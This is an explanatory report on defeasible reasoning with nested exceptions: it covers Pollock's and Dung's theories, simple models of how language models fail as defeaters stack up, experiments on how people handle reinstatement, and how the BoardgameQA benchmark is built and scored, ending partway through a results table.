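# How language models' accuracy falls as exceptions to exceptions stack up

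## How a rule with nested exceptions is evaluated

In defeasible reasoning, the premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so one more fact can overturn the conclusion even though every premise is still true. Most reasoning with rules is defeasible, because most rules have exceptions, and many exceptions have exceptions too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the term from law into philosophy in the late 1940s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Defeasible Reasoning*, he was concerned with claims such as "there is a contract", which special circumstances can defeat even when the facts satisfy the standard definition of a contract. According to the philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, artificial intelligence researchers found the same problem in the early 1980s without knowing the philosophical work, and named it nonmonotonic logic.

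The problem has come back with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On several benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), these models do worse as layers of exceptions or conflicts between rules multiply. To judge these results, readers need to know how the correct answer is determined and exactly what is increasing, since it could be any of several things.

A museum's price board might have three lines. Every visitor pays for entry. Visitors under 18 enter free. The free entry does not apply to visitors who come with a tour group.

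A woman of 40 who comes alone pays, because only the first line applies to her. A boy of 15 who comes alone gets in free under the second line. A girl of 15 with a tour group pays, because the third line cancels the free entry that the second line would have given her, so the first line applies again. A man of 40 with the same tour group also pays under the first line. He meets the third line's condition, but that line has no effect because it can only cancel free entry, which the second line never gave him.

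A *defeater* is a rule or fact that, when its condition holds, stops another rule from deciding the case. The line about under-18s is a defeater of the base rule, or an exception. The line about tour groups is a defeater of that defeater, or a *counter-exception*. *Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the term "defeater-defeater". A rule is *triggered* when the facts of the case meet its condition, and *in force* when it is triggered and no defeater that is itself in force stops it. For the girl, the free-entry line is triggered but not in force, so the base rule applies again. This is *reinstatement*, the return of a defeated conclusion because its defeater has itself been defeated. *Defeat depth* is the number of defeaters stacked above the base rule. A plain rule has depth 0, a rule with an exception has depth 1, and the museum's board has depth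 2.

### Rebutting, undercutting and preference

The two defeaters on the museum board work differently, a distinction that goes back to Pollock. In his example, someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells this person that not all swans are white. His statement is a *rebutting* defeater, a reason for the opposite conclusion. Then Simon, whom the person trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement is an *undercutting* defeater. It removes the support that Herbert's word gave, without giving any reason to think that all swans are white or to doubt that Herbert said what he said. On the museum board, free entry for under-18s rebuts the duty to pay, and the tour-group line undercuts the free entry. Once the free entry is undercut, the duty to pay comes from the first line, not from the tour-group line.

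Undercutting works in only one direction, but rebuttal, as Pollock points out, is symmetrical. Herbert's word and the white swans count against each other, so without Simon the two arguments defeat each other. In Pollock's simpler example, Jones comes into a windowless room and reports that it is raining, then Smith comes in and denies it. Without other evidence, one should form no belief about the weather. Pollock calls this collective defeat.

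A rule with the opposite conclusion is an exception only if something establishes that it takes priority. Sometimes background knowledge does this. *Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Antoniou and Batsakis, 2023) illustrates this with two puzzles. In one, Republicans are typically hawks, Quakers are typically not, and Nixon is both. In the other, birds typically fly, penguins typically do not, and Tweety is both. The puzzles have the same form, but only the second has an answer, which is obvious because everybody knows that penguins are a kind of bird and that the narrower rule should prevail. The museum's visitors read the line about under-18s in the same way.

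A test designer can avoid relying on such knowledge by adding a *stated preference*, an explicit instruction that one rule prevails over another when they conflict. Defeasible logic, a formal system that *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* credits to Donald Nute, does this with a superiority relation. *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic* (Antoniou, Billington and colleagues) illustrates the relation with two rules: birds fly, and birds with broken wings do not. Without a ranking, the logic yields no conclusion about whether a bird with a broken wing flies. If the second rule is ranked above the first, it follows that the bird does not fly. The ranking has an effect only between rules with contradictory conclusions.

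In the same logic, "defeater" has a narrower meaning than Pollock gives it. It is a rule that can block a conclusion but never establish one. Antoniou and colleagues give the example that a heavy animal might not be able to fly. Heaviness doesn't prove that the animal can't fly, but it is enough to stop the inference that it does. Such a rule resembles Pollock's undercutter, but it blocks a conclusion however one reaches it, whereas an undercutter attacks one particular inference. Comparing experiments requires Pollock's wider sense, in which exceptions of both kinds are defeaters.

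### The recursion for a simple chain

Suppose now that each defeater bears only on the rule directly beneath it and wins against that rule, either because it undercuts it or because a preference ranks it higher. Number the rules from the bottom, with 0 for the base rule and 1 to $n$ for the defeaters. Let $t_i$ be true when rule $i$ is triggered and $v_i$ be true when it is in force. Then

$$v_n = t_n, \qquad v_i = t_i \wedge \neg v_{i+1} \quad \text{for } i < n.$$

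The topmost rule is in force if its condition holds. Any other rule is in force if its condition holds and the rule just above it is not in force. The verdict on the case is $v_0$. Koons (2021), in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning*, derives much the same statement from Pollock's definitions: a step in an argument is undefeated exactly when the steps it rests on are undefeated and everything that defeats it is defeated.

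Evaluation starts at the top, because the top rule is the only one whose outcome does not depend on another rule. Pollock works through the swan example in this order. Nothing attacks Simon's remark, so it stands. It therefore defeats Herbert's testimony, which restores the conclusion about white swans.

Give the museum a fourth line: in January, the restriction on tour groups does not apply. The chain now has three defeaters. For the girl of 15 who comes with a tour group in January, every rule is triggered. The January line is in force ($v_3$ true). The tour-group line is therefore not ($v_2$ false), the free entry is ($v_1$ true), and the duty to pay is not ($v_0$ false). She gets in free. If she comes in February instead, $v_3$ is false, which makes $v_2$ true, $v_1$ false and $v_0$ true, and she pays. With three defeaters there are eight possible visitors:

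| Under 18 | Tour group | January | Unbroken run | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | yes |
| no | no | yes | 0 | yes |
| no | yes | no | 0 | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 1 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | no |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | no |

When every defeater is triggered, the values of $v$ alternate down the chain, starting with true at the top. The base rule, if its own condition holds, therefore stands exactly when the number of defeaters is even. Dung (1995) reached this result in more general terms in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. His theory considers only which arguments attack which, not what they are made of. In his example, one person puts forward $A_0$, another attacks it with $A_1$, the first replies with $A_2$, and the second attacks that with $A_3$. If they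 stop there, $A_0$ is defeated, because $A_3$ defeats $A_2$ and so leaves $A_1$ standing. Arguments at an odd distance from $A_0$ along such a chain indirectly attack it, and those at an even distance indirectly defend it.

An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments if that set attacks each of the argument's attackers. Dung's procedure starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds every argument that is acceptable with respect to the current set, until there are no more to add. The result is the grounded extension, the set of arguments that a cautious reasoner should accept. In the dispute above, $A_3$ enters first because nothing attacks it. $A_1$ enters next because $A_3$ attacks its only attacker. The process then stops, with $A_0$ still outside the set.

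An untriggered rule contributes no argument, and this breaks the chain. For a boy of 15 who visits alone in January, there is no $A_2$. The January line is triggered but has nothing to attack, so free entry stands in the first round. The outcome depends on the length $L$ of the *unbroken run*, which is the series of triggered defeaters counted upward from the base rule until the first untriggered one. Defeater $L+1$ is either untriggered or does not exist, so defeater $L$ is in force whatever happens further up, and the rules below it alternate between defeated and in force. If its own condition holds, the base rule stands when $L$ is even and falls when $L$ is odd.

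The number of triggered defeaters is therefore a poor guide to whether the base rule stands. The base rule falls for the boy, who has two, but stands for the man of 40 with a tour group in February, who has one. Treating the base rule as defeated only when the count is odd gives the right verdict in just five rows of the table. It is always right when every defeater is triggered, though, which is one reason such shortcuts can be mistaken for correct evaluation.

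The run can also be much shorter than a test question's nominal depth. Suppose a test designer stacks ten defeaters and decides by coin toss whether each is triggered. In half of the questions, the first defeater is untriggered and the run has length 0. In another quarter, the run stops at 1. Three in four questions can therefore be answered without considering any defeater above the second.

A simple chain has exactly one correct verdict. Pollock shows that when no path of inference and defeat loops back on itself, there is only one consistent way to mark each step as defeated or undefeated. Dung proves the corresponding theorem for any set of arguments without an endless sequence of attacks. Neither result covers the Nixon puzzle, because its two arguments attack each other. Dung's cautious reasoner accepts neither argument, while a bolder reasoner could defend either one.

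### Depth, hops, conflicts and parallel exceptions

*Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou, 2024) adapts a family of artificial rule sets that help distinguish defeat depth from related quantities. The rules are about whether imaginary creatures are "Arkons", so background knowledge can't help. In the simplest set, one creature is an Arkon; if it is, then typically a second one is; and if the second is, then typically a third is. Concluding that the third is an Arkon takes two *reasoning hops*, or steps of inference from the facts to the answer. A version with a hundred rules takes a hundred hops, but its defeat depth is still 0 because no rule opposes any other. A model that fails on it has therefore failed to follow a long derivation, and the failure is not evidence of how well it handles exceptions.

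The number of conflicts can also grow without adding depth. In an example from Antoniou and colleagues, the platypus is a monotreme and has fur, each of which suggests it is a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, each of which suggests it is not. One preference ranks the monotreme rule above the egg rule, and another ranks the fur rule above the bill rule, so the platypus comes out a mammal. The winning rules defeat two contrary rules, but no rule defeats the winning ones, so the depth is 1 and would stay at 1 with ten more such pairs. Tachmazidis and colleagues build larger cases by arranging disputes in a tree. The smallest one they print has three disputed creatures, each with one rule for and one against, and a preference that settles every dispute in favour of "Arkon". Adding a level to the tree gives seven disputes and one more hop but leaves the depth unchanged.

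A rule can also have several exceptions at the same level. Suppose the museum admits under-18s, over-65s and teachers free, with no further conditions. These are three defeaters at depth 1. The recursion must now check all of them, so the base rule is in force if its condition holds and *none* of its direct defeaters is in force. It doesn't matter whether the number of triggered exceptions is odd or even. A 70-year-old teacher triggers two exceptions and gets in free, just as she would with one. If the second were instead an exception to the first, she would have to pay.

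Legal texts often combine parallel exceptions with exceptions that take extra reasoning steps to apply. Antoniou and Batsakis gave ChatGPT an imagined Privacy Act that forbids collecting personal information unless a court order authorises it, and that accepts as a defence the destruction of illegally collected information before anyone has looked at it. For someone accused under that ban, the court order and the destruction are parallel exceptions. The Act also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector has permission to collect personal information. Applying this exception requires first working out whether that permission exists, which adds a reasoning step but not a level of nesting.

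A true stack appears in the rule sets that Tachmazidis and colleagues call "levels". Each creature in a series numbered 0 to $n$, except the last, is typically an Arkon, but if the next creature is an Arkon, then typically it is not. Whether creature 0 is an Arkon therefore depends on creature 1, which depends on creature 2, and so on. They note that creature 0 can be proved to be an Arkon when $n$ is odd but not when $n$ is even. This appears to reverse the museum result because no rule supports the claim that creature $n$ is an Arkon, so the topmost of the $n$ defeaters is never triggered and the unbroken run has length $n-1$. In the version without preferences, a defeated creature's two rules tie, which leaves open whether it is an Arkon.

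In this construction, every additional level adds two more rules, a longer text, another conflict and another step of inference, so a fall in accuracy from $n = 2$ to $n = 5$ could come from any of them. The museum board allows a cleaner comparison. Its four lines stay the same for every visitor, and changing only the visitor's age, company and month of arrival moves the unbroken run from 0 to 3.

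## Three explanations of the errors and what each predicts

If a model becomes less accurate as the unbroken run on the museum board grows from 0 to 3, it may be applying only some of the exceptions. That would produce a *parity pattern*, in which errors occur mainly at odd depths or mainly at even depths. The model may instead be answering by the last exception it meets, whether or not that exception affects the verdict (a *last-exception reading*). Or it may be working through the chain correctly but losing track of which rules are in force (a *tracking failure*).

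Each explanation amounts to a procedure that goes wrong in predictable places. The derivations below are original to this report and use only the recursion for a simple chain, arithmetic and a few assumptions, stated where they are used.

### Applying too few exceptions

When every defeater is triggered, the base rule stands at even depths and falls at odd ones. A model that applies the first exception and then stops will answer "falls" at every depth from 1 up, so it will be right at depths 0, 1, 3 and 5 and wrong at 2, 4 and 6. At the museum, this model would give free entry to the 15-year-old girl who comes with a tour group in February, although she should pay.

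A model that ignores exceptions always answers "stands", so it is right at even depths and wrong at odd ones. Between depths 1 and 2, its accuracy would rise from zero to 100%, while the accuracy of a model that stops at the first exception would drop from 100% to zero. A test with only these two depths could therefore suggest either that nesting destroys accuracy or that it improves it.

A real model probably won't take the same shortcut every time. If a model evaluates the chain correctly on 70% of questions and stops at the first exception on the other 30%, it scores 100% at odd depths and 70% at even depths from 2 on. The gap between the two scores is the share of questions on which the model takes the shortcut.

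The zigzag also shrinks when some defeaters are untriggered. If a coin toss decides whether each defeater is triggered, a model that stops at the first exception scores 100% with one defeater, 75% with two, 87.5% with three and about 81% with four. Its score settles near 83% as more are added. Accuracy on a benchmark of this kind could therefore look fairly flat even for a model that never reinstates anything.

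Research on negation gives some reason to take the exception-ignoring procedure seriously, because a negation, like an exception, should often change the answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation and found that models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, often gave the same answer to both. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most models were almost perfect on positive prompts and much worse on negated ones. Yet a separate measure of sensitivity showed that the models were reacting to the negation internally, and disabling certain "shortcut" components improved their answers. By analogy, a model that answers with the base rule at depth 1 may have detected the exception without changing its answer. The analogy is loose, though, because the model must also check an exception's condition against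 the facts.

### Following the last exception

On a fully triggered chain, following the last triggered exception always gives the right answer. That exception counts against the base rule if its number is odd and for it if its number is even. Working through every layer recursively gives the same answer. A model could therefore be perfectly accurate at every depth while reading only one line, and testing it on more fully triggered chains would not distinguish this procedure from correct reasoning.

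Untriggered defeaters can expose it, but only in chains with at least three defeaters. Suppose the unbroken run has length $L$, so defeater $L+1$ is untriggered. If any later defeater is triggered, the last triggered one is number $L+2$ or higher. Number $L+2$ gives the right verdict, because $L$ and $L+2$ are both odd or both even. A wrong answer first becomes possible at number $L+3$, which is 3 when the run has length 0. This happens for the man of 40 who comes with a tour group in January. The January line is the last one he triggers, and taken alone it would give him free entry, but he must pay. A benchmark that stops at depth 2 therefore cannot catch this mistake, whichever defeaters it triggers.

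A cruder version of the procedure follows the last exception *mentioned*, without checking whether its condition holds. On the board with the January line, it gives everyone free entry, which is wrong for five of the eight possible visitors. It also gets every fully triggered chain right.

This assumes that the text lists the exceptions in the order of the stack, but a test designer can shuffle the lines. If the tour-group line comes at the end of the board, a model that follows the last triggered line will charge the 15-year-old girl who comes with a tour group in January, even though she should get in free. After shuffling, even fully triggered chains can distinguish this model from one that reasons correctly.

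The evidence is mixed on whether language models give more weight to the last line. *ConInstruct* (2025) inserted a constraint that conflicted with one already in an instruction, placing it either before or after the original. GPT-4o judged which constraints the answers satisfied, and those placed later were more likely to be satisfied. But Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found the opposite when both lines were in the same message. They gave 14 open-weight models tasks with incompatible instructions, such as two different ways of capitalising field names, and scored the replies with code. Most of the models ran both with and without step-by-step thinking, which made 26 combinations of model and mode. Of the replies that followed either line, between 72% and 95% followed the first. When the lines came in separate messages, that share fell to between 23%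 and 63%, and in 16 of the 26 combinations more replies followed the later message than the earlier one.

Neither experiment tested exceptions. An exception usually has wording that ties it to the rule it limits, which the two instructions about capital letters lacked. But explicit ranking may not remove the problem entirely. When Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions by priority and stated that the lower number takes precedence, the results ruled out 95% compliance for every model, even with two priority levels.

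Unlike a last-exception reading, a preference for the *first* exception in a message would produce the parity pattern, because the model would apply that exception and neglect the rest. The zigzag in accuracy could therefore come from the order of the lines rather than from a limit on nesting. Shuffling the lines would test this explanation too. If it is right, the errors would move with the position of the exception in the text.

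### Losing track of which rule is in force

Now suppose a model uses the right procedure but carries it out unreliably. Going from the top of a fully triggered chain to the base rule takes $n$ steps, and each step should reverse the result of the one before. Let $e$ be the chance that a step goes wrong, the same at every layer and independent of the other layers, and let $a_n$ be the chance that the final verdict is right. The verdict is right after $n$ steps if it was right before and the last step succeeds, or if it was wrong before and the last step fails:

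$$a_n = (1-e)\,a_{n-1} + e\,(1-a_{n-1}), \qquad a_0 = 1.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $a_n - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(a_{n-1} - \tfrac12)$, so each layer shrinks the model's advantage over guessing by the same factor. Hence

$$a_n = \frac{1 + (1-2e)^n}{2}.$$

With $e = 0.05$, accuracy is 0.95 at depth 1, 0.905 at depth 2, 0.865 at depth 3 and 0.828 at depth 4. It declines smoothly towards 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing.

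A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, because two errors can cancel. At depth 4 with $e = 0.05$, the chance of four faultless steps is 0.815, slightly below the accuracy of 0.828. At depth 10, about 11% of the right answers involve mistakes that cancel. With $e = 0.2$, the share is about 27% at depth 4. A benchmark that checks only the final yes or no will count these answers as correct.

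The same formula covers the model that ignores exceptions. Such a model never reverses anything, so it gets every step wrong and $e = 1$. Accuracy is then 1 at even depths and 0 at odd ones. If $e$ is between one half and 1, accuracy zigzags, and the zigzag fades as the chain grows. If $e$ is between 0 and one half, accuracy falls smoothly. The shape of the curve therefore gives some evidence about the kind of error, but only on chains whose defeaters are all triggered.

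When some defeaters are not triggered, accuracy depends on the length of the unbroken run of triggered ones. If the model reads every trigger correctly and errs only when reversing a result, an untriggered defeater acts as a fresh start, because it is not in force whatever the model concluded about the layers above it. With an error rate of $e = 0.05$ per reversal and three defeaters each triggered by a coin toss, average accuracy is about 96%, compared with 86.5% at the same nominal depth when all three are triggered.

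The assumption of a constant, independent $e$ is the weakest part of this derivation. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested a related assumption, that each output token (a word or part of a word) has the same independent chance $r$ of being wrong. The chance of an entirely correct output of length $l$ would then be $(1-r)^l$. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts, and this formula did not fit the data well.

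They propose instead that small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of the model that weighs earlier tokens, and that an answer goes wrong once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. For a task of length $c$, their version gives

$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)},$$

where $r$ is now a noise rate, $q$ is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ is its incomplete form. Accuracy stays close to 1 for short tasks and then drops. The fit was good on most tasks, although the formula failed completely on one. Among the successes was a task that resembles a chain of defeaters: start with a number, multiply it by one given number and add another, then repeat with the result.

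That curve has a different shape from the one for constant $e$, which falls most at the first layer. A benchmark that finds almost no errors at depths 1 and 2 and many at depth 5 counts against a constant $e$, but not against tracking failure in general. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives another reason why the rate might vary. It divides tokens into a few key ones, where errors concentrate, and many more that are almost certain from context. In a chain of exceptions, the key tokens would presumably be where the verdict reverses, so extra words that add no layer would barely reduce accuracy.

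Errors are also probably not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models artificial histories with a chosen share of mistakes before their next turn. Accuracy fell as the share of mistakes rose, and larger models were no more resistant. The Qwen3 models that think step by step before answering did not show the effect. But *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that reasoning models, though far more precise, were also less likely to get an item right after earlier mistakes. Because those mistakes were the models' own, part of this result could reflect hard questions that cause errors both early and late, a problem that planting the mistakes avoids.

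If one mistake makes another more likely, a model can make more mistakes and still give the right yes-or-no verdict more often, because a second mistake can undo the first. Suppose the chance of a mistake at each layer is 0.05, but rises to 0.5 after a mistake at the previous layer. Accuracy at depth 2 is then 0.928, compared with 0.905 if the errors were independent.

### Eight cases that separate the procedures

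When the base rule's own condition holds, three defeaters can be triggered in eight patterns. The table lists the defeaters in each pattern in order, starting with the one just above the base rule, with 1 for triggered and 0 for untriggered. "Stands" and "falls" refer to the base rule. One column gives the result of the counting shortcut, which treats the base rule as defeated when the number of triggered defeaters is odd.

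| $t_1t_2t_3$ | Correct verdict | Last triggered exception | Counting triggered exceptions | First exception only | Ignoring exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | stands | stands | stands | stands | stands |
| 001 | stands | falls (wrong) | falls (wrong) | stands | stands |
| 010 | stands | stands | falls (wrong) | stands | stands |
| 011 | stands | falls (wrong) | stands | stands | stands |
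| 100 | falls | falls | falls | falls | stands (wrong) |
| 101 | falls | falls | stands (wrong) | falls | stands (wrong) |
| 110 | stands | stands | stands | falls (wrong) | stands |
| 111 | falls | falls | falls | falls | stands (wrong) |

On five of the patterns, exactly one shortcut fails. That shortcut is following the last exception on 011, counting on 010, stopping at the first exception on 110, and ignoring exceptions on 100 and 111. Three of the four shortcuts therefore get 111 right, even though it triggers every exception and looks like the hardest case.

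Averaging accuracy over the eight patterns would be misleading. Stopping at the first exception gets 7 of the 8 right, more than any other shortcut, although it cannot handle a counter-exception at all. Following the last exception gets 6, and the other two shortcuts get 5. A benchmark that reports one accuracy figure per depth would rank the shortcuts without showing what is wrong with any of them.

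*Patterning* (2026) describes a close parallel in small neural networks trained to recognise properly nested parentheses. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing marks but in an invalid order. A network could therefore reach perfect accuracy on the training data either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Earlier work cited in *Patterning* found that independently trained networks fell into two distinct groups, one for each rule. Only the omitted sequences could show which rule a network had learned, just as patterns such as 010 show which rule a model uses for exceptions.

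Tracking failure has no column because its errors are random. Under the assumptions above, it causes no errors on the four patterns that begin with 0. With $e = 0.05$, it causes errors on 5% of cases with 100 or 101, 9.5% with 110 and 13.5% with 111. Repeating the same case with different wording helps distinguish it from a fixed shortcut, which should give the same wrong answer each time, while a tracking failure should occur in only some of the repeats. The answers of a model that switches between shortcuts could also vary, but its errors would still cluster on the patterns where those shortcuts fail.

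### Partial reinstatement in people

So far a conclusion has been either in force or not. Psychological experiments suggest a fourth possibility, in which a counter-exception only partly restores a conclusion. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. In one of their problems, the first argument is that the battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt. The argument against this is that the battery is new as of today, so it works. The argument against that one is that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

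Each participant solved 18 problems, drawn from six sets of arguments in three versions each: the first argument alone, with the attack, and with both the attack and the defence. They rated the conclusion of the first argument from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating was 5.9 for the argument alone, 4.0 after the attack and 5.2 after the defence. All three differences were statistically significant. The defence recovered a little under two thirds of the loss, whereas Dung's theory predicts a full recovery.

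Rahwan and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment hold back their own objections until the experimenter raises one, and then begin to think of others. But their own check on the materials points to a simpler explanation, that the recovery is partial because the defence only partly removes the attack. When a separate group of 18 people rated the *attacking* argument's conclusion, the defence lowered their average rating only from 5.1 to 4.1. That is about the midpoint of the scale, which means they still thought the conclusion was about as likely to be true as false.

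The recovery was also incomplete in a second study with 47 people. Half of the design used "floating" reinstatement, in which two arguments each defeat the attack but contradict one another. For example, Cody is a rabbit in one argument and a cat in the other, so either way he isn't a bird. Dung's cautious reasoner accepts nothing here, because every argument has an attacker. The participants still regained about as much confidence as those who saw a single defending argument.

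In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the basic experiment with 103 complete sets of answers. The average rating was 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the defence. In a second experiment, participants saw all three arguments at once and gave an average rating of 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21. This counts against the idea that the surprise of a new objection causes the drop. In a third experiment, participants read the general rules beforehand, for example that nobody can change a battery when the garage is closed. Their ratings were higher both before the attack and after the defence, but the gap between the two remained.

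*Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) takes the original results as support for graded belief, meaning that people treat reinstatement as a matter of degree. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues are more cautious, because participants may not have understood the arguments as the experimenters did. For example, a closed garage is evidence against a new battery, but a new battery is also evidence that the garage was open. Someone who sees the two arguments as attacking each other has no reason to restore the first conclusion in full. Background beliefs and the order of presentation, which never varied, could also have lowered the ratings.

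Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022) addressed some of these problems in *Reasoning on conflicting information*. They chose arguments whose direction of attack earlier studies had checked, and asked students to accept each argument, reject it or leave it undecided. Of their 130 students, 45 judged simple reinstatement. They most often accepted the reinstated argument, but their first answers did not differ significantly from an even split between the three options. After small-group discussion, they largely converged on acceptance. With only 45 people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of guessing, but it suggests that reinstatement takes some effort even when the attacks are clear.

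A model could follow a graded procedure that replaces "in force" with a strength $s_i$ between 0 and 1. On a fully triggered chain, let the top defeater have $s_n = 1$ and every rule below it $s_i = 1 - d\,s_{i+1}$, where $d$ is the share of a rule's strength that a full-strength defeater removes. With $d = 1$ this is the ordinary recursion, and with $d = 0$ exceptions have no effect. For $d = 0.8$, the strength of the base rule is 1 at depth 0, then 0.2, 0.84, 0.33 and 0.74 at depths 1 to 4. If the model answers "stands" whenever the strength exceeds one half, its first mistake comes at depth 11 for $d = 0.8$ and at depth 3 for $d = 0.6$. In both cases, all mistakes fall at odd depths, where the base rule keeps too much strength, so weak defeat can produce a parity pattern in deep chains even though the model applies every exception. At shallower depths, the weakness would be visible only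 in the probability the model gives each answer.

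## BoardgameQA: conflicting rules with stated preferences

A test can distinguish the shortcuts described above only if some of its questions contain an exception that is overridden by another exception. BoardgameQA seems likely to include such questions, because its questions contain conflicting rules, state which rules take priority, and come in versions of increasing "depth". Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe it as, to the best of their knowledge, the first dataset for multi-hop reasoning with contradictory inputs.

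Each item describes a board game whose players are animals. It lists facts about the state of the game, the rules, and preferences between pairs of rules, and the model must decide whether a statement is true. The correct label is *proved* if the statement follows once the preferences resolve every conflict, *disproved* if its negation follows, and *unknown* if neither does.

In one item, the frog has $81, the lion $48 and the dog $3. Under Rule 1, the frog builds a power plant near the cat's fields if it has more money than the lion and the dog combined. Under Rule 2, anything that attacks the cat's fields does not build a power plant near them. Rule 2 outranks Rule 1. The correct answer is that the frog builds the power plant. Rule 1 applies because the frog has more than the other two's combined $51, and Rule 2 does not apply because nothing in the item shows that the frog attacks the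 cat's fields.

BoardgameQA includes the sum to make the problem harder. By default, half of the rules that start directly from the given facts require some arithmetic or outside knowledge, such as the fact that Montreal is in Canada.

### How the generator builds an item

A program writes the items by working backwards from the answer. It starts with a statement $q$ that should come out true and a number of hops $d$, and follows these steps:

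1. If $d$ is 0, add $q$ to the facts and stop.
2. Otherwise, add a rule $r$ whose conclusion is $q$, and note its premises.
3. With probability $p_{\text{Conf}}$, add a rival rule $r'$ whose conclusion is the opposite of $q$.
4. If there is a rival, choose the type of conflict. With probability $p_{\text{ConfType1}}$ it is Type 1: $r$ outranks $r'$, and the program keeps all or some of the premises of $r'$. Otherwise it is Type 2: $r'$ outranks $r$, and the program drops one premise of $r'$.
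5. Repeat the whole procedure for every premise of $r$ and every premise kept from $r'$, with $d-1$ hops.

Kazemi and colleagues illustrate this with the statement "the dog attacks the cat" and one hop. The program first adds the rule that anything that unites with the lion attacks the cat. It then creates a conflict by adding the rule that if the dog respects the cat, it does not attack the cat. The conflict is Type 2, so the second rule outranks the first, but one of its premises is left unsupported. Its only premise is "the dog respects the cat", so the rule cannot apply. The remaining premise, "the dog unites with the lion", becomes a fact because no hops remain. The finished item has one fact, two rules and one preference, and its label is "proved".

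With two hops, the program would add a rule that implies the dog unites with the lion, instead of stating this as a fact. It might also add a rule that conflicts with the new one.

To make a "disproved" item, the program builds a "proved" one and negates the question. For an "unknown" item, it randomly changes the facts, rules or preferences until a solver can derive neither the statement nor its negation from them.

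In a Type 1 conflict, the preferred rule decides the answer, as the rule about under-18s does for the 15-year-old boy who comes to the museum alone. In a Type 2 conflict, the preferred rule is missing a premise, so the weaker rule decides, as it does when the 40-year-old woman pays.

Type 2 relies on the convention that a rule does not apply unless its condition can be shown to hold, even if nothing shows the condition to be false. The item above gives no way to show that the dog respects the cat, so the rule that requires this does not apply. If the statement in the question itself can be neither proved nor disproved, however, the answer is "unknown".

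### Conflicts along a proof

BoardgameQA has no case like the girl of 15 who comes with a tour group, where an exception has its own exception. Each pass through the procedure adds one rule for a statement and at most one against it, but never a third rule to defeat the second. Some of the printed items go slightly beyond the published algorithm because two rules outrank the same opposing rule. These are parallel exceptions, like free entry for under-18s and for teachers, so they don't add a level. In the two items that Kazemi and colleagues print in full, no rule both outranks one rule and ranks below another.

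A counter-exception could also arise indirectly. If another rule defeated a premise of the preferred rule in a Type 2 conflict, the weaker rule would decide the outcome only because the preferred rule had lost its support. This would be a form of reinstatement. The generator does not produce this case either, because it repeats the procedure only to make premises true, and the premise it drops never had a supporting fact or rule.

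A rule from one part of the proof also cannot interfere with another part. In each pass, Kazemi and colleagues use only animals that have not yet appeared in other rules, so that later derivations do not defeat earlier ones.

To produce "unknown" items, the program makes random changes, one of which reverses a preference and so could create a counter-exception by accident. But if that change restored a defeated answer to the question, the item would have a definite label, and the program would keep changing it.

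"Depth" in BoardgameQA therefore counts reasoning hops, and the unbroken run of defeats at any one conclusion is never longer than 1. A three-hop item can contain a conflict at every hop and still have a defeat depth of 1. A model that always stopped at the first exception could get every item right, and so could one that followed the last triggered exception. A fall in accuracy on BoardgameQA cannot show a parity pattern in defeat depth, because there are too few levels.

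Many of the conflicts can also be resolved without the preferences. In Type 2, only the weaker rule has all its premises, so a model that ignored the preferences and applied whichever rule it could would choose correctly. In Type 1, the program may keep only some of the rival rule's premises, which again leaves only one rule that can be applied. The preference matters only in Type 1 conflicts where both rules are triggered, which make up at most half of all conflicts at the default setting of $p_{\text{ConfType1}} = 0.5$.

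### The results of 2023

Kazemi and colleagues created several variants of the dataset, each with 1,000 training items, 500 validation items and 1,000 test items. The three labels are equally common, so always giving the same answer scores about 33%. In the default version, $p_{\text{Conf}}$ is 0.5.

The models are now several generations old, so their scores don't describe current models. BERT-large, a small model, was trained to predict the label directly. T5 XXL was trained to write out a proof and then the label. PaLM, then Google's large language model, was tested in two conditions. In the *few-shot* condition, the prompt contained one solved example per label, with its proof. In the *prompt-tuned* condition, training adjusted only a numerical prefix to the prompt and left the model itself unchanged.

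The paper's charts give no values, but the version that Kazemi and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference includes counts of each model's answers for each correct label. The percentages below are calculated from those counts. "Definite items" are those whose correct label is "proved" or "disproved".

| Model | Hops | All items right | Definite items right | "Unknown" items right | Answers of "unknown" |
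|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 1 | 66% | 77% | 44% | 21% |
| | 2 | 37% | 43% | 24% | 22% |
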